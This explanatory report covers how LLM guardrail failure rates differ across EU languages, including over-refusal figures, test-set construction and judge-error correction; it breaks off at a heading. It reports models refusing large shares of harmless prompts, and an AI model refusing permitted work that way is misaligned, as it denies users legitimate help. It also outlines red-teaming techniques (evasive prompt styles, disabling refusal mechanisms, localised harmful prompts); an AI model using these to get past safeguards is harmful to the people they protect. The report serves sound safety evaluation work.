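# Safety guardrail failure rates in European languages other than English, and whether the gap can be measured

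## What is a guardrail failure, and how is its rate measured?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in dozens of languages. A guardrail is any mechanism developers use to keep a model from giving harmful answers, such as instructions for a crime or encouragement to self-harm. It fails when a harmful prompt gets a harmful answer, and the failure rate is the share of harmful prompts for which this happens. Research papers mostly call this the attack success rate or the jailbreak success rate, where a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the guardrails.

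Someone who writes to a chatbot in Polish or Maltese may not get the same protection as someone who writes in English. The language gap is the failure rate in a language minus the failure rate in English, in percentage points. If the rate were 5% in Polish and 3% in English, the gap would be 2 points.

One reason to suspect a gap is that most safety work is done in English. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that researchers had designed most training methods and tests for languages with plenty of data, especially English. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies from 2021 to 2025 and cited an earlier count in which 78.5% of safety datasets were in English only. Safety work in other languages also tends to start from English.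 In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) found that translation from English was the main way of producing data across 37 benchmarks. They give the example of DuoGuard, a safety filter said to support 29 languages. English makes up 81.4% of its seed data, while French, Spanish and German together make up less than 19%.

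The larger European languages are among the non-English languages that safety datasets cover most often. In the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues, French and Italian rank right after Chinese, and German, Spanish and Portuguese are also in the top ten. But very few datasets span 24 or more languages. For many EU languages, then, few people have checked whether guardrails are weaker than in English, though the lack of testing doesn't prove that they are.

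### Trained refusals and safety classifiers

After a model has learned language from web text, its developer can build refusal into the model itself by training it further on examples of good conduct. One common method, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of answers to the same harmful prompt, one a refusal and the other compliant, and adjusts the model to make the refusal more likely.

Disabling a model's refusal mechanism shows how much that mechanism reduces harmful answers. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces RefusEU, a set of harmful prompts with refusals and harmful answers in 12 European languages. The researchers ran its test prompts on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and on a copy with the refusal mechanism disabled. Averaged over the languages, the ordinary model gave harmful answers to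 3.0% of the prompts and the modified copy to 67.9%.

A safety classifier is a separate, often much smaller model that labels a text as safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) traces the current design back to Llama Guard, a 2023 language model that sorts both prompts and answers by a list of risk categories. Some newer classifiers have more than two labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a "controversial" label for texts whose status depends on context or on the operator's policy. Others cover a single language. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained the Polish classifier described in *Bielik Guard* on 6,885 Polish texts that more than 1,500 volunteers had rated.

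In a product that uses both kinds of guardrail, a classifier may check the prompt before the model receives it. If the classifier labels the prompt "unsafe", the user gets a stock message instead of a response from the model. Otherwise the model either answers or refuses. A classifier may then check the answer before the user sees it. A harmful answer reaches the user only if none of these stages stops it.

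The failure rates of successive safeguards multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful English prompts, and the classifier that checks its answers misses 10% of the harmful ones. Harmful answers then reach the user for 0.2% of the prompts. If the figures in another language are 4% and 30%, the result is 1.2%, so the model's failure rate has doubled but the product's is six times as high. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stages it covers. The RefusEU figures above are for a model on its own, whereas a test of a finished commercial product also covers any safeguards its operator has added.

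### What gets counted

Researchers agree on the general idea of a failure but not on the details. Krasnodębska and colleagues, in the RefusEU paper, had two safety classifiers label each answer and used a third model when they disagreed. Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, sorted answers into accepted, rejected and unclear, and counted only accepted answers as failures. "Unclear" covered nonsense, off-topic replies and replies without any usable content. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, scored answers from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal) and counted everything from 1 to 3 as unsafe. A rambling, half-compliant answer could easily be a failure under the five-point scheme and "unclear" under the three-way one, so failure rates from different papers are hard to compare directly. A gap between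 two languages within one paper is more trustworthy, provided that the judge (the person or model that labels the answers) is equally reliable in both.

Measuring a safety classifier's performance takes more than one number, because the classifier screens safe texts as well as unsafe ones. The table shows a hypothetical test of 1,000 texts.

| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
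| Unsafe texts | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Safe texts | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier labels safe, 30 of 100, or 30%. Many papers report its complement, recall, which is 70% here. The false alarm rate is the share of safe texts that the classifier labels unsafe, 18 of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, 70 of 88, or about 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which comes to 2 × 70 / (2 × 70 + 30 + 18), or about 74%. The harmonic mean is low if either one is low, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything or next to nothing.

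Precision and F1 depend on how many unsafe texts the test set contains, which is a weakness when comparing languages. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts are unsafe, the same classifier, with the same 30% miss rate and 2% false alarm rate, flags 7 unsafe texts and about 20 safe ones. Its precision falls from 80% to about 26%.

Real tests also show that precision depends on the share of unsafe texts. The smaller Bielik Guard model had a precision of 98.5% on a set of 520 Polish prompts that were all toxic, where a false alarm can only mean the wrong category of harm. On real user prompts, most of them presumably harmless, Wróbel and colleagues measured 77.65%. If half the texts in a German test set are unsafe but only a tenth of those in a Czech one, a difference in F1 between the two languages may come entirely from the test sets. Miss rates and false alarm rates do not have this problem, though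 they still depend on how difficult the texts are.

### Over-refusal

A failure rate is almost impossible to interpret without the matching over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests a model refuses. A model that refused every request would have a failure rate of zero in all 24 EU languages, but it would be useless. A low failure rate could mean that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or just that it refuses too many of both.

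Kanepajs and colleagues gave five leading models of 2024 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each official EU language. The harmless prompts came from a collection of borderline cases that models tend to refuse by mistake, so high refusal rates were expected. Going by the baselines of the fitted regression lines, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted about 1% of the harmful prompts and refused about 89% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4o accepted about 6% and refused 37%. The other three models also fit the pattern fairly well, with fewer harmful prompts accepted where more harmless ones were refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted about 1% and refused 71%, and Mistral Large 2 accepted nearly 8%, the highest failure rate of the five, and refused 39%. Newer models have replaced all five, but a failure rate is still hard to interpret without the refusal rate for harmless prompts. On failure rates alone,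 Gemini 1.5 Pro looks several times safer than GPT-4o, but at least part of that difference comes from its greater readiness to refuse anything that looks risky.

The trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and accepting harmless ones can differ between languages within a single model. Mustafa and Wu describe a benchmark, LinguaSafe, on which Claude complied with harmful prompts less often in Arabic and Thai than in English, but was more often oversensitive to harmless ones. Failure rates alone would have made Arabic and Thai speakers look better protected. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review systematically measure over-refusal.

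The trade-off between misses and false alarms is easier to see in classifiers, because the developer sets it by choosing the score above which a text counts as unsafe. When Wróbel and colleagues corrected the threshold for crime in the smaller Bielik Guard model, the false alarm rate on real user prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, but the miss rate on the 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, rose from 29.8% to 44.3%. This suggests checking the false alarm rate too when a classifier has a higher miss rate in one language. If the false alarm rate is lower in that language, the threshold may simply be too high for it. If both rates are higher, the classifier is worse at telling safe from unsafe texts in that language.

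### The 24 official languages of the EU

Explanations of the language gap usually involve how much text in each language a model had to learn from. Developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers use a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as a stand-in. Kanepajs and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Their 2024 figures place the EU's official languages as follows.

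| Resource level | Languages, with share of Common Crawl in 2024 |
|---|---|
| High (above 1%) | English 43.8%, German 5.3%, Spanish 4.6%, French 4.2%, Italian 2.6%, Portuguese 2.1%, Dutch 1.8%, Polish 1.8%, Czech 1.03% |
| Medium (0.1% to 1%) | Swedish 0.68%, Romanian 0.58%, Hungarian 0.56%, Greek 0.56%, Danish 0.45%, Slovak 0.40%, Finnish 0.35%, Bulgarian 0.30%, Croatian 0.21%, Slovenian 0.16%, Lithuanian 0.16%, Estonian 0.13% |
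| Low (below 0.1%) | Latvian 0.09%, Irish 0.007%, Maltese 0.004% |

The levels don't show how much the languages' shares differ. English has about eight times the share of German and roughly ten thousand times that of Maltese. Czech and Latvian are so close to a cut-off that a modest change in the archive, which publishes new figures every month, could move them to another level. The levels differ less in number of speakers. The three low-resource languages are the first mother tongue of about 2.2 million people in the EU, compared with 83 million for the medium level and 336 million for the high level.

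Other papers define low-resource languages differently. The RefusEU paper by Krasnodębska and colleagues counts Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource, although Polish and Czech each exceed 1% of Common Crawl and only Latvian is low-resource by the Common Crawl cut-offs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the model above, the paper reports an average failure rate of 18.5% in low-resource languages and 2.0% in high-resource ones. But the low-resource average includes both Latvian at 34.55% and Polish at 2.25%, so it is about eight times the Polish rate. Polish also had a lower failure rate than Spanish, Italian and Portuguese.

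A language can also be short of things other than web text. Mustafa and Wu distinguish a lack of data from a lack of tests made for the language and a lack of institutions that could build them. A language can have plenty of one and little of another.

### Chance, confidence intervals and p-values

Every failure rate is measured on a limited set of prompts. Another set of the same kind would give a somewhat different rate, and this variation is called sampling error. Most chat models also choose their words partly by chance, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran each prompt ten times.

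On the RefusEU test, which has 1,400 prompts per language, Llama 3.1 70B gave 46 harmful answers in English, a failure rate of 3.29%, and 79 in Latvian, a rate of 5.64%. The question is whether this gap of 2.4 percentage points is larger than chance alone would explain.

A confidence interval puts a range around a measured number. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true value 95% of the time. For a failure rate p from n prompts, a simple version is p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For English that gives about 2.4% to 4.2%. A similar formula for the difference between Latvian and English gives a gap of 0.8 to 3.9 percentage points. The interval excludes zero, but it is wide, so the data fit a gap that hardly matters about as well as one that would make the Latvian rate more than double the English rate.

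A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the model's true failure rate is the same in English and Latvian. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the measured one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. A standard test for two separate sets of prompts gives a p-value of about 0.0025, or one chance in 400. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this gap easily qualifies. (When both languages share the same prompts, a paired comparison is the better test.) The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it accounts only for chance. It could be just as low if the gap arose because the Latvian prompts were harder to refuse or because the judge made more mistakes in Latvian.

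A high p-value is also easy to misread as evidence that there is no gap. Suppose the test had used only 100 prompts per language and found 3 failures in English and 6 in Latvian, roughly the same rates as before. The p-value would be about 0.5, far from significant. The English rate alone could plausibly lie between 1% and 8.5%, by a formula better suited to small counts. A test that small could not distinguish a gap of two or three points from no gap.

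## How is a safety test set built in several European languages?

A guardrail may fail more often in one language because it is weaker there or because the test prompts are harder. Researchers cannot tell which from statistics alone, so the reliability of a measured gap depends on the quality of the test set. They have four main ways to get harmful prompts in several languages: translating English prompts, generating prompts separately in each language, adapting translated prompts to the local culture, and having native speakers write new ones.

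| Method | What stays the same across languages | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Translating English prompts | The request and most of its details | Translation errors, and how natural the wording sounds |
| Generating prompts separately | The instructions, harm categories and number of prompts | Each individual request, and how hard it is to refuse |
| Adapting prompts to local culture | The outline of the request | Names, groups and events, and how serious the request is |
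| Having native speakers write prompts | At most the instructions and harm categories | Everything else, including the writers' skill |

A translated set is a parallel test set, in which each prompt has the same meaning in every language. It suits testing whether a model treats the same request differently in Polish and in English. It is less useful for measuring how well a model protects Polish speakers in practice, because a request that makes sense to an American may not be one that anybody in Poland would make. Prompts by Polish writers are better for that, but they are harder to compare with English prompts, since a higher failure rate in Polish could just mean that the Polish writers were better at getting past guardrails.

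### Translating English prompts: M-ALERT

In *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues built M-ALERT by translating the English test set ALERT into French, German, Italian and Spanish. It has about 15,000 prompts per language across 32 narrow categories of harm, such as tax crime and cannabis.

The researchers first tried general-purpose language models as translators, but these often wrote in the wrong language or answered the prompt instead of translating it, so they switched to systems built for translation. In the final version, three systems (Opus-MT, Google Translate and TowerInstruct) supplied candidate translations, and COMET, a program that estimates translation quality, scored each one from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring candidate went into the test set. The researchers dropped the 0.2% of prompts for which no candidate scored above 0.5.

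Choosing translations by their COMET score is bound to raise the average COMET score. For a more independent check, Friedrich and colleagues used a second program, MetricX, which scores from 0 (best) to 25, and had fellow researchers rate a random sample of 100 prompts. The average MetricX score was 0.95, and the average human rating was 0.95 out of 1. An earlier version that used only Opus-MT scored slightly worse, with averages of 0.99 on MetricX and 0.93 in the human ratings.

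These are good scores, but they measure how faithful a translation is overall, and the harm in a prompt may depend on a single word. Friedrich and colleagues found that the systems sometimes lacked information about particular cultural movements, and that a sentence translated accurately into one language could lose a part in another. One of their sample translations shows a small shift in meaning. The English prompt is a prejudiced question about why so many members of a religious group are terrorists. The German, French and Spanish versions keep that sense, but the Italian version reads more like a question about why there are so many terrorists from that group.

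The ten models in the main test date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. The table shows failure rates as judged by Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. Each rate is an average over the 32 categories, weighted equally.

| Model | English | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
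| Mistral Small | 6.5% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 2.4% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Aya 23 8B | 31.2% | 33.4% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 35.6% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 5.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| Command R | 8.2% | 12.6% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.2% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

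English has the lowest failure rate of the five languages for three models (Llama 3, Aya 23 and Command R) and the highest for three others (Llama 3.1, Mistral Small and Gemma 2). For the remaining four models, it falls in between. English therefore has no general advantage over the other four languages, all of which have plenty of web text.

Averages like these can hide large differences between categories. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to none of the English prompts about tax crime but to 32% of the Italian ones. Llama 3.1's failure rate is 1.8 percentage points higher in English than in German. About 1.3 of those points come from a single category, propaganda, where the model failed on 45% of the English prompts and 3.5% of the German ones.

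Friedrich and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and concluded that the translations were not to blame, but their example leaves some room for doubt. The English prompt asks for a "fake news article" about Donald Trump, and the model responded with an obvious spoof about hamburgers, which counted as unsafe. The German prompt asks for a "gefälschten Artikel", a forged article, and the model refused. The English phrase can easily mean a spoof, whereas the German sounds more like fraud, so the two prompts may not be equivalent.

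A parallel test set also lets researchers compare verdicts across languages for each prompt. GPT-4o's answers were safe for 97 to 98% of the prompts in each language, but the verdict was the same in all five languages for only 95% of prompts. Friedrich and colleagues interpret such differences between languages as a sign of inconsistent safety training, but some must be due to chance, because running the same English prompt twice would also sometimes produce different verdicts.

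### How mistranslation biases a gap

Kanepajs and colleagues used only Google Translate to translate the prompts for their test of all 24 EU languages. They then checked by hand the 19 harmful prompts that had got past the guardrails in Latvian, and found that translation had made 2 of them harmless. The test had wrongly counted the answers to those two as failures.

When the gap is small, two prompts can change it substantially. Suppose a model accepts 19 of 100 test prompts in Latvian and 15 in English, a gap of 4 points. Two of the 19 turn out to be harmless in Latvian, and the model had refused the English originals of both. Dropping these two prompts from both languages leaves 17 of 98 in Latvian and 15 of 98 in English, which halves the gap to about 2 points.

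A model is more likely to accept a harmless prompt than a harmful one, so prompts that lost their harm in translation are overrepresented among the accepted ones. Their share of all prompts is probably less than a tenth. In the hypothetical test, the two mistranslated prompts could easily be the only ones among the 100.

Mistranslation can also make the failure rate outside English too low, depending on what counts as a failure. Kanepajs and colleagues counted a prompt as a failure if the model accepted it, so prompts that lost their harm in translation could raise the rate. Friedrich and colleagues had a classifier judge the prompt together with the answer. A helpful answer to a prompt that has lost its harm will usually pass as safe, which lowers the rate and hides a gap between languages. A prompt so garbled that the model replies with nonsense has the same effect.

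Translation errors affect only the non-English prompts, because the English prompts are the originals. Machine translation also tends to be worse in languages with little text, so translation errors could produce the pattern that Kanepajs and colleagues were testing for, with more failures in those languages. They accept that mistranslation may bias their results and could overturn those of borderline significance.

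To catch translation errors, fluent speakers could check the translated prompts before the test, including those a model would refuse. Researchers could also write prompts in Latvian and translate them into English, so that any translation errors would be in the English version. A gap that appeared in both directions would be hard to attribute to translation errors.

### Generating prompts separately: RefusEU

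For RefusEU, Krasnodębska and colleagues took Polish instructions for writing harmful questions and translated them with the translation service DeepL into 11 other languages. A language model then wrote new questions in each language, so the questions themselves were not translated. The instructions specify one of 14 harm categories, a particular offence and one of ten styles, such as slang, misspellings or a false claim of authority.

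Language models are better at writing unsafe test questions in some languages than in others. In a trial with 500 prompts per language, 97.6% of the questions Mistral Small 24B wrote in English were unsafe, as the instructions required, compared with 97.0% in Polish, 71.0% in Slovenian and 61.6% in Czech. Llama 3.1 70B did worse, with 73.8% in English and 20.6% in Slovenian.

The researchers then generated more than 100,000 questions per language and filtered them. They kept a question only if it was in the right language and two safety classifiers both labelled it unsafe. Each question also needed a refusal that both classifiers labelled safe and a harmful answer that at least one of them labelled unsafe. The harmful answers came from a model with its refusal mechanism disabled. Just over 4,000 questions per language remained. Of these, 1,400 form the test set, 100 for each harm category,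 and the rest are for training.

All 12 languages therefore have the same number of test prompts in the same categories. But the Latvian questions may not be as hard to refuse as the English ones, and the filters might cause a difference. If the classifiers detect only blatant harm in Latvian, the filters remove the subtler Latvian questions. Blatant questions are presumably easier to refuse, so the measured Latvian failure rate would be too low.

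Krasnodębska and colleagues checked 100 random examples per language by hand. Between 98 and 100 of the questions in each language were dangerous, and nearly all fitted their category. The requested style was present in 88 of the Latvian questions, 79 of the English ones and only 61 of the Polish ones, and the difference between Latvian and Polish is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the styles are meant to get past guardrails, so the Latvian questions may be harder for a model to refuse than the Polish ones even if its safety training works equally well in both languages. These counts are rough because the reviewer read everything in machine translation into English, which easily loses slang and misspellings. For the same reason, the check could not show whether the questions sounded natural to a Latvian.

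RefusEU's questions are less tied to an English original. One of the Slovak questions cites a Slovak intellectual property act by number, which no translated American prompt would do. But RefusEU has no pairs of prompts with the same meaning, so a comparison of two languages has to treat their prompts as two separate samples. This makes small gaps harder to detect.

### Adapting prompts to local culture: MSafeTemp

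Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tried to include local content while keeping prompts comparable across languages, as translated prompts are. Their dataset, MSafeTemp, uses templates, which also help because a language model with good guardrails may refuse to translate a harmful prompt.

Each template starts from an existing English prompt, called a seed. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, replaces the few words that make the seed harmful with labelled blanks, such as "target group". The remaining text is harmless enough to translate. Gemma translates it and then fills the blanks directly in the new language. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks the results at each stage.

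The blanks can take generic harmful terms that could appear in any language, local terms such as slurs or the names of extremist movements, or harmless terms that turn the prompt into an ordinary request. The local terms come from a "cultural card" for each language, a list of a few dozen relevant groups, organisations, events and loaded concepts. Gemma wrote the cards and another model checked them. A local term has to fit the blank and make sense in the whole sentence, and it must not swap the roles of victim and perpetrator. Only 27% of the templates in the main test set could take a local term.

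That test set is based on 200 seed requests from HarmBench, a widely used English collection. It covers 60 languages, including all 24 official EU languages, though the Portuguese is Brazilian. Each seed has three templates per language, a translation and two rewordings, and each template gets up to five sets of generic harmful terms. With the local and harmless versions, the set has 216,486 prompts. They provide much less evidence than that number suggests, because they are all variations on the same 200 requests. A second collection, with 2,500 seeds in 44 languages, is mainly for training, but 500 of its seeds are set aside for testing.

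The generic and local versions of a German prompt share a seed, a template and a language, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the local term. English has no local versions, so a comparison of local German prompts with English ones varies both language and content.

Local terms can also change how serious a request is. One HarmBench seed asks for a message that encourages people to join in harassment. In a generic German version, football fans harass a referee, while in the local version a far-right movement harasses naturalised citizens. Olmo 3 7B, an open model, refused all five generic versions but complied with the local one. Translating the seed would not have found this failure. However, the two requests differ in far more than local detail, and Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that a local term can make a prompt more severe than its label, which comes from the English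 seed.

With the rest of the wording fixed, local and generic terms led to failures about equally often. But fewer than half of the requests that failed with at least one kind of term failed with both. Local prompts may therefore be more useful for finding failures that translation misses than for measuring a gap.

### Prompts by native speakers

Neuwinger and colleagues consider human red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers out of a model, the highest-quality method. But recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and expensive, and human-made sets rarely cover small languages at scale. Krasnodębska and colleagues credit a 2024 project with the first human-annotated collection of adversarial prompts in several languages, which covered eight. Other sets, such as PL-Guard for Polish, cover a single language, so they cannot show a gap with English on their own.

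According to Kanepajs and colleagues, training with just 900 human-annotated prompts, half of which required local knowledge, cut a model's failure rate by more than half in one experiment. They reckon that producing such prompts for all 24 EU languages would require a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading model, which already exceeded $100 million in 2024.

The eight-language collection separates "global" harms, which people would recognise anywhere, from "local" ones, which depend on a country's history or culture. A similar division could help researchers compare languages. They could translate the global prompts into every language to measure the gap, and use the local prompts to find other failures in each country.

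### Matched harmless prompts

Measuring over-refusal also requires harmless prompts, ideally ones that closely resemble the harmful ones. Kanepajs and colleagues drew their harmful and harmless prompts from two separate parts of an English collection called OR-Bench, so the two sets differ in topic and wording as well as in harm. In MSafeTemp, harmless prompts use the same templates as their harmful counterparts. For example, a question about where to buy something might name an illegal weapon in one version and a stage prop in the other. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the phrasing or the language rather than the harm.

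Good matches are hard to produce. The checking model accepted only 61% of the candidates for the HarmBench part, and about three quarters of those it rejected were still unsafe. Neuwinger and colleagues also set aside prompts that have a legitimate purpose but would reveal dangerous details if answered completely. Refusing such a prompt is not clearly a mistake, so they measure over-refusal only on prompts that a model can safely answer in full.

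People with professional experience in AI safety or content moderation checked the labels by rating prompts in languages they spoke fluently. The 15 completed questionnaires, in 11 languages, contain 300 judgments of prompts labelled harmful and 300 of prompts labelled harmless. The raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They called 19% of the harmless labels wrong, were unsure about 12% and skipped 3%. Many disputes concerned fictional or toned-down requests that still seemed harmful to the rater.

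Wrong labels of this kind distort over-refusal rates, making cautious models look worse than they are and permissive ones look better. Suppose 19% of the "harmless" prompts are in fact harmful, and a cautious model refuses all of those and 5% of the others. Its measured over-refusal rate is 0.19 × 100% + 0.81 × 5%, or about 23%, although its true rate is 5%. A model that answers every prompt gets a perfect score of 0%, even though 19% of the prompts it answered were harmful.

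OR-Bench seems to have the same weakness. The judge model used by Neuwinger and colleagues labelled around 20% of OR-Bench's prompts as harmful. Some of the refusals that Kanepajs and colleagues counted as mistakes, including those by Gemini 1.5 Pro, may therefore have been correct.

Wrong labels distort a comparison between languages most when their share differs from one language to the next. The raters endorsed 79 of 80 labels in both German and English, but only 22 of 40 in Greek. This could make over-refusal figures for Greek much less reliable than those for German, but a single person rated the Greek prompts and was unsure about ten of them. Raters of the same language can also disagree a lot, as the two for Ukrainian did on 13 of 40 prompts. The Greek prompts also had the lowest average score for naturalness, 3.4 out of 5 against 5.0 for German, so clumsy wording may have made them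 hard to judge. With only one or two raters per language, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the labels and how much from the raters.

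## Can the judge of the answers be trusted equally in every language?

Even with perfect prompts, a test's results depend on the judge's accuracy. If the judge makes more mistakes in Latvian than in English, the measured failure rates can differ even if the model is equally safe in both languages.

### Who judges the answers

Researchers usually have a language model label the answers, because large tests produce far more than fluent human raters could read. Zhang and colleagues, for example, collected 1.9 million answers. Some researchers also have people check a sample.

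The model judge usually reads each answer in its original language. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a list of forbidden content and a scoring guide, both in English. The guide's scale runs from 0, for invalid or missing answers, to 5. An answer that refuses the harmful part and gives only general information gets a 4 and counts as safe, while a refusal that leaks some useful details gets a 3 and counts as unsafe. Telling these two apart takes a good understanding of the answer's language.

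While building MSafeTemp, Neuwinger and colleagues found that a model judge sometimes described a prompt as harmful in its reasoning and then returned the opposite verdict. They then asked the judge for a separate yes or no on each criterion and had a program combine the results. They also dropped a model's grammar check, because most of the errors it flagged in a German audit were not errors.

Researchers could instead translate every answer into English, where the judge is probably most reliable. But translation can turn a garbled answer into fluent English, or lose the detail that made an answer dangerous. English answers need no translation, so these errors would affect only the other languages, as errors in translated prompts do.

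For RefusEU, Krasnodębska and colleagues judged answers with the classifiers Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard-Qwen and used GPT-4o-mini to break ties, which amounts to a majority vote among three judges. If each judge missed 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would miss 2.8% of harmful answers and wrongly flag less than 0.3% of harmless ones.

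In practice, the judges will often misclassify the same answers, which makes the benefit of voting smaller. When Krasnodębska and colleagues compared the three judges on RefusEU's questions, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o-mini agreed most closely. If the same is true for answers, GPT-4o-mini, the tie-breaker, will usually agree with Llama Guard 3, and the vote will mostly match Llama Guard 3's classifications.

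### How judge errors create a false gap

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers it labels harmless. In the terms used for classifiers, they are one minus the miss rate and one minus the false alarm rate. Together they determine the failure rate that the judge reports:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

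Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5% in both English and Latvian. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 in English, the measured rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.01 × 95% = 5.70%. If its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.97 in Latvian, the measured rate is 0.90 × 5% + 0.03 × 95% = 7.35%. The 1.65-point gap comes entirely from the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two languages.

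Most of the error here comes from the judge's lower specificity in Latvian. Because 95% of the answers are harmless, the higher false alarm rate adds 1.9 points to the measured Latvian rate, while the lower sensitivity subtracts only 0.25. With a much less safe model, the same judge would make Latvian look safer than English. If the true rate were 50% in both languages, the measured rates would be 48.0% in English and 46.5% in Latvian. The two effects cancel out at a true rate of about 29%.

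More prompts make a false gap look more convincing. With 1,400 prompts per language, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.65-point gap would run from about −0.2 to 3.5 points. With 3,000, it would run from about 0.4 to 2.9, making the false gap statistically significant.

Error rates that are the same in both languages distort the comparison less, because they only shrink a real gap. If the English figures above applied in both languages, the judge would measure a true gap of 2 points as 1.88.

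### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be turned around:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Latvian, this gives (0.0735 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0435 / 0.87, or 5%. The method comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for tests with model judges.

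Researchers estimate the judge's error rates by comparing its labels with those of fluent speakers on a sample of answers. Each language needs its own sample. Correcting the Latvian rate with the English error rates would give 6.8%, which leaves a false gap of about 1.8 points, slightly larger than before the correction.

The estimated error rates are themselves uncertain, and this widens the confidence interval. Write p for the observed rate, t for the corrected rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. If the judge labels n answers, and people have labelled a sample of m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

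√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)

The table gives the resulting 95% intervals for the worked example, with 1,400 answers per language.

| | English | Latvian | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 5.70% ± 1.2 | 7.35% ± 1.4 | 1.65 ± 1.8 |
| Corrected, with 200 harmless and 100 harmful answers labelled per language | 5.0% ± 1.9 | 5.0% ± 3.0 | 0 ± 3.6 |
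| Corrected, with 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful answers labelled per language | 5.0% ± 1.5 | 5.0% ± 2.0 | 0 ± 2.5 |

With the smaller sample, the correction removes the false gap but doubles the width of the interval. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. If the judge wrongly flags 6 of 200 harmless Latvian answers, its true false alarm rate could be from about 1.4% to 6.4%. Labelling more harmless answers is therefore the best use of the raters' time when failures are rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also includes a procedure for dividing the labelling to narrow the interval.

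At a failure rate of 5%, raters would have to read about 2,000 answers to find 100 harmful ones. Researchers could use the judge to pick out answers likely to be harmful, but they would then have to adjust for having oversampled flagged answers.

The correction works badly with a poor judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable, and the interval can widen sharply, when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. This value is zero for a judge that guesses at random. The corrected rate can also be negative. If the judge reports a 2.5% failure rate in Latvian and its estimated false alarm rate is 3%, the formula gives about −0.6%.

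*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing one labeled sample per language for every model assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every model's answers. Another method, PPI++, avoids this assumption by using human labels for answers from the model under test, but it requires a new sample for each model.

There is some reason to doubt the assumption. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet re-judge 9,450 answers from three models that GPT-5.2 had already judged. Gemini's verdicts lowered the failure rates of a Grok and a DeepSeek model by about one percentage point each but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 6.5% to 7.8%. Claude's verdicts raised all three rates, including GPT-4o-mini's from 6.6% to 9.7%. GPT-5.2 was thus the most lenient of the three judges towards GPT-4o-mini, which is also an OpenAI model. Earlier studies have found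 that judges can favour their own model family, though three models are too few to establish that here.

### Agreement with human raters

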